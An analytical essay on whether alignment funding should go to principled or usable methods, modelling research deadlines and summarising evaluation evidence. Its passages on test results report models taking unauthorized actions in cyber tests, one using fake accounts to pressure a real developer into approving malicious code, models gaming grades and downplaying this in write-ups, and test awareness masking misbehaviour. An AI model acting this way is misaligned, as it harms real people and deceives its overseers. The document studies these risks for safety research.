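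MIRI is small, so it can reasonably specialize in policy as long as others do the research, and ARC, Wentworth and Lorell, and others are still looking for principled methods. MIRI's fundraising also suggests that policy work does not simply take money from researchers. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of MIRI's roughly 350 donors were new. Some of them might otherwise have funded alignment research, but probably not all of them.

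A policy effort can also fail. MIRI's own governance researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but still allow today's safe applications. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet and that further advances in AI could make it less effective. The prospects have improved since Bourgon wrote in 2024. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI, and MIRI points to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees.

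Fortune (2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI also said that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A pause like this gives researchers little extra time if the companies keep building stronger models elsewhere. MIRI wants an agreement between governments because a company that stops alone leaves the others free to carry on.

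Some people at MIRI doubted that it should concentrate on policy. In a comment attached to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term. She expected more results over the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building consensus among researchers than from substantial regulation. She wanted MIRI to do technical work that supported regulation, such as safety standards based on sound measurements, because she thought strong technical arguments would persuade scientific advisers and regulators better than philosophical ones.

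If she is right, research and buying time compete less than the formula implies. Hubinger wants model organisms partly for the same reason. Even when they yield no remedy, they can provide evidence that the hard problems are real, which he thinks is critical for convincing others to invest in solving them. A funder could count that evidence in t as well as in u, although it would persuade governments to halt AI development only if the experiments kept finding serious problems.

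## Can a principled method be found in time?

The chance that a principled method arrives before the deadline depends on how much of the research extra people can speed up. Nate Soares, whose organization MIRI doubts that any method will be ready, illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of those years into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The remaining 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Different people can work on the chains at once, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years, so the project takes at least that long however many people join. The scarce resource is *serial time*, research time that extra people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before.

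Soares was answering researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work advances alignment even faster. In the toy model, if powerful AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, alignment fails, even if the same work completes all 900 years of work that people can divide among themselves.

Soares thinks that many people can observe how current models behave in parallel, but that theory needs the right concepts, which people find slowly. In his reading of the history of mathematics and quantum physics, a field often builds on a slightly wrong framing until a new generation has learned enough to see the problem and is young enough to look at it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a large and famous field could hardly finish in five years. A few fields with famous turning points are weak evidence that alignment will need such rounds,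 but the basic distinction doesn't depend on the history, because doubling the number of theorists may not produce the right idea any sooner.

### Four steps before the deadline

A simple model of serial time can give a value to F, the chance of finishing before the deadline in the invented example. Suppose that the work needs four steps and that each takes 2.5 years on average. Unlike Soares's four chains, these steps have to follow one another, so the whole takes ten years on average. The length of each step is random, and the chance of finishing it next month is the same however long researchers have already spent on it. The total time then follows an Erlang distribution, the standard formula for a wait made up of several equal stages:

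F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), with x = t / 2.5

t is the number of years until the deadline, and x is the number of steps researchers would finish in that time at the average pace. The part after the minus sign is the chance that they finish three steps or fewer by the deadline.

| Deadline | F | Value of principled work | Value of usable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
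| 5 years | 14% | 0.0021 | 0.004 |
| 10 years | 57% | 0.0085 | 0.004 |

F reaches the break-even point of 27% when the deadline is about 6.5 years away. If the deadline is sooner, the block of effort does more good in usable work. Random variation in how long each step takes helps principled work when the deadline is early, because if every step took exactly 2.5 years, F would be zero for any deadline before year 10.

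Most people are unsure about the deadline. For someone who gives a 50% chance to three years, 30% to five and 20% to ten, F is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 17%. That makes principled work worth 0.0026, roughly two-thirds as much as usable work. About two-thirds of the 17% comes from the ten-year case and only about a tenth from the three-year case, even though three years is more likely.

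For someone with short timelines, then, most of the value of principled work comes from the possibility that the deadline is later than they expect. If they do this work anyway, they should choose projects that would make good use of ten years. Cutting a theory down to fit into three years would gain little, because F is so small over that period, and it might spoil the project if there turns out to be enough time for it to succeed.

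The number of remaining steps matters as much as their length, and nobody can count the steps remaining in alignment theory to within one. With the same mix of deadlines, F is 31% if only three steps remain, which is enough to make principled work the better choice, and 9% if five remain.

### How near is the deadline?

The most closely watched evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less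 than two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, based on growth of about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. But a doubling every 3.6 months is still about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

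A long horizon on METR's tasks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The extrapolation put the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours at the start of September, while OpenAI's data put it at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. Much of the gap comes from the messiness of real work and from requiring 80% success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Critics of Naam's comparison have also suggested that some of the tasks were impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead.

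Anthropic has published much less detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than expected, since AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. One funder, ARIA, has already changed its plans because frontier AI advanced so rapidly.

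Panels of experts give much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. In the most recent large survey they found, from 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The survey's median had moved 13 years closer since a survey one year earlier, and different wordings of the same question could move it by 10 to 15 years.

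The panel's date is probably too late to use as a deadline for alignment, because researchers would need a method before machines outperform people at everything, and perhaps as soon as AI can do most AI research. But F is 97% with 21 years, so giving even a little probability to such a late date changes the result. If the person in the example moved ten percentage points of probability from the three-year deadline to 2047, their overall F would rise from 17% to 27%, and the two kinds of work would be equally good.

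### Does a shorter timeline change the plan?

John Wentworth thinks estimates like these should hardly affect what researchers do until about the last 18 months, which is how long he thinks it would take to put the best available idea into use. Before then, he argues, they should keep looking for better ideas, whether ten years remain or a hundred.

One critic replied that people could work on shortening the 18 months. Paying engineers to fit the best current idea into the models companies are building might be a waste if decades remain, but very important if only a few years do. The critic also argued that many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Asked about a gap of five years instead of 18 months, Wentworth said he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100.

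The critic seems right about the gap between theory and application. If the four steps in the example cover only the theory, and applying it takes another 18 months, F for the mixed deadlines falls from 17% to 11%. If applying it takes only six months, F is 15%. Engineers could start some of that work now by practising on unfinished ideas.

Wentworth's advice also depends on his low opinion of usable methods. Someone who thinks these methods are improving the odds cannot consistently share his indifference to timelines.

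### The record so far

The figure of four steps of 2.5 years each is made up, but the pace of work on theory gives some idea of whether it is reasonable. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell report that they spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, the variables that two different minds can be sure they share. They call this arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. In 2025 they worked mainly on finding the next foothold, and they did not yet know what it would look like.

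They do list what is missing. Their theory can identify which variables a summary of a physical system should contain, such as the energy of a gas, but not the laws that connect them. It also does not settle how a mind should represent the information, or how to produce a realistic detailed example from a summary. They also want to know why people in so many fields describe complicated things with diagrams of boxes joined by lines, and whether such diagrams can capture every natural summary.

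All of these questions start from the physical world. Wentworth and Lorell also want to start from minds, by training different networks on images or video of real things and looking for what the networks represent in the same way. They understand this side less well, but they expect progress on either side to make the other much easier. The two sides are partly separate, so different people could work on them at once.

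One result took two years and the search for the next has taken at least a year, which is roughly consistent with 2.5 years per step. The list of open questions is more worrying, because three more steps seem unlikely to cover it. The time a completed step took is also a poor guide to later ones, since researchers tend to do the quickest work first.

Readers of the update doubted both the pace and the method. One thought progress looked slow given how close Wentworth and Lorell believed they were. This reader compared them to the followers of Aristotle whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended studying many particular concepts first. The reader had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, so the criticism of the method is more useful than that of the pace.

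Another reader questioned singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that Wentworth and Lorell think is probably a foundation for the side that starts from minds. Its basic version describes an ideal learner that tries every possible setting of a network. Real training moves from one setting to a neighbouring one, so what a network learns depends on the route. If the reader is right, the theory needs more work before anyone can build on it.

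Ambitious interpretability has made more visible progress. Researchers in the field look for *circuits*, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than 1,500 channels across over two dozen attention heads, and the researchers did not try to explain the network's other main components. By 2025 Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person could often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

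The comparison makes the newer work look somewhat better than it should, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained new models to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models, perhaps one small part of a model at a time. As of January 2026, ARC's researchers had not explained even the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*.

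Much of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. Gao's next goal is to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. One reader wanted to start with even simpler networks, fully understanding those with one layer before moving on to two and then four. Another reader, who favours ambitious interpretability, thinks a promising research programme should mean one that "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. In the example, F is 57% with ten years and 3% with three, so the defence works only for people who expect to have most of a decade or expect AI to shorten the steps.

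### How much faster AI could make the steps

Serial time limits thousands of copies of an AI model working in parallel just as it limits thousands of extra researchers. But a model can also think faster than a person, and it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of students. If AI made each of the four steps three times faster, F would be 48% with only three years left, far above break-even. If one step still took 2.5 years on average while the other three sped up, F would be 26%, just below break-even.

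Mathematics gives the best reason to expect a large speed-up. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu took up a question about an optimization method, which had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how he worked with ChatGPT, which kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back in. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

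Since then AI has needed much less help. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., February 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia had tried 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved four open questions on its own, though most of its solutions were quite elementary. Three months later, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, according to The Quantum Insider, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. A threefold speed-up now looks far too low for a step that consists of proving a known statement.

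AI has done much worse at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to devise a new way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable's method brought no improvement.

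Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data still failed to match it. The task had a numerical score, so a lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the difficulty. But this is a single task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company already has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. People at the company still judge which ideas to pursue.

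Tasks that depend on judgement are harder still for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Automated alignment research follows the same pattern, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner's successes were on measurable kinds of misbehaviour.

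Attempts to rank research fields by how easily AI could speed them up put alignment theory at or near the bottom. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten fields from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Alignment theory comes last with 4.04, mainly because researchers can rarely tell whether they are making progress and the work depends on new insights. Interpretability gets 5.53. The five safety fields average 5.21, against 6.45 for five fields that make AI more capable. The writer formed these rough judgements in about a week, partly with ratings from AI models. The scores also leave out how much of each field's work people can divide among themselves, so they ignore serial time completely.

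Theory's one advantage in that ranking is that it needs almost no computing power for experiments, so extra AI labour would not have to wait for chips. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* also puts theoretical alignment and agent foundations at the bottom. A reader of that post added that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are also the most important. Another guessed that all the fields would become automatable at about the same time, once models could do open-ended research of any kind. If so, the order matters less, but theory would gain little until then.

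### Is there anything for a prover to prove?

A prover needs a precise statement. Alignment theory has some, such as the theorem about natural latents, but much of the work is finding out what the statement should be. The list of open problems in *Learning Theory*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a useful sample.

A few of its problems are nearly ready. One is whether there is a computable set of hypotheses about the world, with a preference for simple ones, in which an agent could find the best plan in a reasonable amount of time. Mathematicians know how to state every part of that problem, and a model could search for such a set or try to show that none exists. Another concerns debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The problem is to find a learning rate that guarantees training will settle into a state where honesty is the best strategy.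 To prove this, researchers would first need a mathematical model of the training that is simple enough to analyse and close enough to real training to be useful.

Many of the others need a definition first. One is to define a measurable sign that a model is hiding goals that differ from the ones its training was meant to give it. Another is to find the few quantities that would be enough to describe how a network with billions of parameters changes during training. A third is to turn the idea that true explanations fit together more tightly than deceptive ones into a precise hypothesis. A proof-checking program is little help here, since it can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people mean by deception.

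AI can still contribute to finding concepts. Quanta Magazine describes how five mathematicians looked for the largest possible value of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve wrote a program to find large values. When the mathematicians worked out what the program was doing, they discovered that the structures it had found were higher-dimensional cubes. They had not asked for cubes, and nobody had noticed them in about 50 years. But people had to give the system a number to maximize and recognize what the answer meant. Alignment theorists could use the same method wherever they can find a suitable number to maximize.

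These cases suggest that AI will speed up one part of each step much more than the rest. Suppose proofs and calculations take up a third of the 2.5 years, and AI reduces them to almost nothing while the search for the right statement takes as long as before. Each step then becomes only 1.5 times faster. With three years left, F rises from 3% to 11%, not to 48%. But for the mixed deadlines it rises from 17% to 33%, enough to make principled work the better choice. Most of that gain comes from the five- and ten-year deadlines.

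AI may also bring the deadline closer by speeding up the research that makes models more capable. If the steps become 1.5 times faster and all three deadlines arrive in half the time, F falls to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years usually expects it because they think AI will accelerate AI research. Their deadline already includes that acceleration, so they should add only the help that theory gets, to avoid counting the effect twice. Someone who uses dates from a 2023 survey probably needs to bring the deadline forward as well.

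## How robust would each kind of method be?

A principled method that arrives in time still has to work. In the invented example, the chance that it works and that developers use it (r) has been 0.5 so far. The example has no such term for usable methods, but their robustness affects the split between the middle and hard worlds. There is much more evidence about usable methods because developers publish test results with every major model, although models increasingly recognize the tests.

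### What a clean score is worth

Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that some of the model's internal features became active when it read emails meant to provoke it into blackmail, which suggests that it had noticed something artificial about them. Suppressing these features made misbehaviour more common in some cases, but the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The tests had exaggerated the model's improvement, but nothing suggested that it had got worse, and the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that it had only been pretending to be aligned.

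Outside observers disagreed about how large the exaggeration was. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that the low deception rates came partly from test awareness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that awareness was not the main cause, because the scores also improved in situations that could easily have come up in ordinary use, where the model could not have known it was being tested. This argument is strong for everyday exchanges but weaker for elaborate scenarios such as blackmail, which matter most for takeover avoidance and rarely occur outside tests.

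Test awareness has grown since then. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often. Anthropic now looks for unspoken awareness too. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 32% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect that awareness had on behaviour.

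We can roughly correct for those 43% by assuming that the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and that it would otherwise have misbehaved as often in those transcripts as in the rest. The true rate would then be 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured one, which is not alarming if the measured rate is low. But the scenarios that look most like tests are probably the ones that tempt a model most, so without the suspicion it may have misbehaved far more often in those transcripts than in the rest.

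*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more direct check. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. On a task with a tempting shortcut, it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For Fable 5.1, an earlier version, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Fable 5.2 still cheated on a public programming task with flawed grading. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mostly on traps it can recognize. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

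In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might push past a warning because it thinks the test is measuring persistence.

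Test scores can therefore be too good or too bad, depending on what the model thinks the testers want. This matters for robustness because developers improve usable methods by testing a model, fixing the problems they find and testing again. Their training techniques could keep working after the tests stop showing which ones work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests testing models on records of real high-stakes use, such as the work that AI companies' own researchers do with them. Hubinger expects models to eventually recognize even these as tests, because the records describe the past and real use keeps changing, but he thinks the method would delay the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which the auditors try to provoke failures.

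### When the people were real

In the summer of 2026, some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 turned out to involve real people. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

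In the audit, Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and was internally aware that it was transgressing. But the company also ranked it ahead of almost all earlier Claude models on alignment, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have expected nine runs in 43.

The institute's researchers then repeated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Test awareness can thus make a model more dangerous as well as make it look safer, since a model that believes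 real people are simulated has less reason to spare them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low from very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit. The model was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the limits people had set. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

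Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the test. The published results do not show which explanation is right. If training is the reason, existing methods dealt with a serious failure within months. If the models are recognizing the test, developers may have improved little except the models' ability to spot an evaluation.

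### Caught and fixed?

Some researchers find the same record reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, the agency that had funded work on mathematical guarantees, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

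Part of their reason is that language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing. In the 2010s many researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated environments, as game-playing systems did, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people value. Garriga-Alonso thinks models now understand human values "fairly innately". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, says simple ways of using AI to help people oversee AI have worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability.

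Anthropic and the institute have also made repairs after some of these failures. Anthropic identified training data that had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of tests and left it out when training Opus 4.5. It has also added test scenarios modelled on real incidents. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

How well developers catch failures is less clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts, and in August staff came across the fourth case, which dated from January, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to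 review. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

The wide scan is good evidence that such incidents are rare, although it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. The seven-month delay is more worrying. It did no lasting damage to the research, because the developers still controlled the model and could correct it. But iteration depends on finding faults while developers can still correct them, and they might have much less time to do so with a more capable model.

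### The threats that have not arrived

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger named three ways training might produce a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He revisited them in late 2025, so his probabilities are a rare written record of how much the evidence has changed someone's mind.

| Threat | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text creates a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
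| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | no new figure |

He lowered the first because a model that learns only to predict text should become a predictor, not an agent, and this has held as models have grown much larger. He and his colleagues had argued this in early 2023, so he never thought most of the danger lay there.

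The second threat has appeared, but only in a form that people can easily detect. Hubinger expects it to become harder to detect as models become more capable. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours characters from fiction about AI, whose misbehaviour is theatrical. He thinks the blackmail cases come from something like this. A more capable model could convincingly play a superintelligence as it imagines one would really behave. Training would then favour such characters, and the misaligned ones among them could be much better at hiding.

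The third threat worries him most, and it would be the hardest to correct. Once an agent fakes good behaviour to protect its goals, rewards based on results no longer push against those goals, because the agent produces the right results anyway.

We cannot combine the three probabilities into a single estimate without knowing how the threats overlap. But Hubinger revised only the smallest, and even if the threats never occurred together, the total would fall only from 35–50% to 31–45%. Two years in which most models behaved fairly well changed his view very little, because he thinks those years did not test the main dangers.

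Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader would like over what the user asked for. This shows that more of the same training can make a fault worse, though it does not yet show an agent with long-term goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The report also acknowledges that relevant behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, either of which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

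The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful about the trend but still unhappy with where it leads. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which he wrote in March 2026, plots his intuitions instead of data. One graph shows alignment improving, but more slowly than the stakes rise. As an example with invented numbers, if a model's rate of harmful actions falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while people give it ten times as many tasks and each mistake does ten times as much damage, expected harm rises tenfold.

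The most encouraging evidence Barak gives is that alignment kept improving after models outgrew what human supervisors could reliably check. He attributes this partly to the absence of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. But he adds that models already understand their situation well, so if they became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Much of the middle world therefore depends on the absence of significant scheming or collusion, which could change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

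### Does understanding make a method last?

Sparse autoencoders provided a partial test of the hope that understanding makes a method more robust. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

One use is to build a classifier that detects from a model's activations whether, for example, a request is harmful. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern in the activations that separates the training examples, including accidental ones that won't appear in new cases. A classifier that uses only a few recognizable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that interpretable classifiers would work better on data unlike their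 training data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team had similarly poor results when it used the autoencoders for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

Sparse autoencoders helped researchers discover things they had not thought to look for. They revealed features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, signs that models plan ahead, and a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. So the tool captured something real, but being meaningful to people did not make a feature a more reliable guide to new cases.

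A defender of ambitious interpretability could fairly answer that this did not test full understanding. Autoencoders leave a large part of the activations unexplained, and a list of recognizable features does not explain how the network uses them. The failed prediction should lower r somewhat for methods that are expected to be robust only because people can read them. It is weaker evidence about methods that would explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict it, because no such method exists yet to test.

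### What a guarantee covers

Mathematical guarantees might seem to be the exception, since a proof does not stop being valid when a model becomes more capable. But a proof about an AI system has a limited form. If the world behaves as a certain model W describes, then the system will not violate a certain specification S, except with some small probability ε. Let w be the chance that the world differs from W in a way that matters, and s the chance of a harm that S does not forbid. Then

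chance of harm ≤ ε + w + s

The proof controls only ε. If ε is one in a billion, w is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the chance of harm could still be as high as 0.3, and a stronger proof would hardly change that.

Anthropic's four incidents show how w can go wrong. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. If a gatekeeper had proved that no action inside the simulated network could reach a real system, the proof would have been correct for the network in W but would not have applied to the one the evaluators had actually set up.

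A specification that forbids harming real people needs a test for whether somebody is real. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model often got this wrong, and a gatekeeper with the same information, such as a user name and some messages, might have got it wrong too. A stricter specification could forbid contact with anybody outside an approved list, which is easy to check, but it would also rule out much of the work that people want agents to do.

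The theorem about natural latents has the same kind of limit, because it covers only agents that make nearly the same predictions. A system much more capable than people would be valuable largely because it made better predictions than they do. Where its predictions differ greatly from theirs, the theorem does not apply, and people may most need to know what the system means in those cases.

Still, even an incomplete guarantee has the advantage that somebody has to write its assumptions down. An engineer can check an assumption like "this network has no connection to the internet" in a few minutes. When a steering vector or a round of extra training stops working, there is no such list to go through. Explicit assumptions should therefore raise r compared with a method that merely happens to work, provided that people check them and the most important ones are simple enough to check.

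### Methods that nobody adopts

Because r also includes adoption, a method with a 90% chance of holding and a 10% chance of adoption has an r of only 0.09.

The most obvious obstacle is inefficiency. Some researchers build networks that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining ordinary ones afterwards. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress there, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. Developers readily adopt methods that need few resources, as Anthropic did with steering, which is why Christiano discards uncompetitive ones.

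Regulation could make an expensive method worth adopting. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but will not come without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard people accept for nuclear reactors. Someone who expects strict rules can reasonably use a higher r for expensive methods than someone who expects a race.

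A method can also arrive too late to be adopted. A theory completed a month before the deadline counts as finished in F, but developers would have no time to build it into a model's training, so r would be close to zero. If the research time used to estimate F already includes 18 months for putting the theory into practice, lowering r for the same delay would count it twice.

### The bet with a different r

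In the invented example, principled work is the better choice when F, the chance of finishing in time, is above

0.004 / (0.3 × 0.10 × r) ≈ 0.133 / r

The table gives the result for three values of r. The last column gives the deadline at which F reaches that point, under the model of four steps of 2.5 years each.

| r | Break-even F | Deadline needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | about 11.4 years |
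| 0.5 | 0.27 | about 6.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | about 5.1 years |

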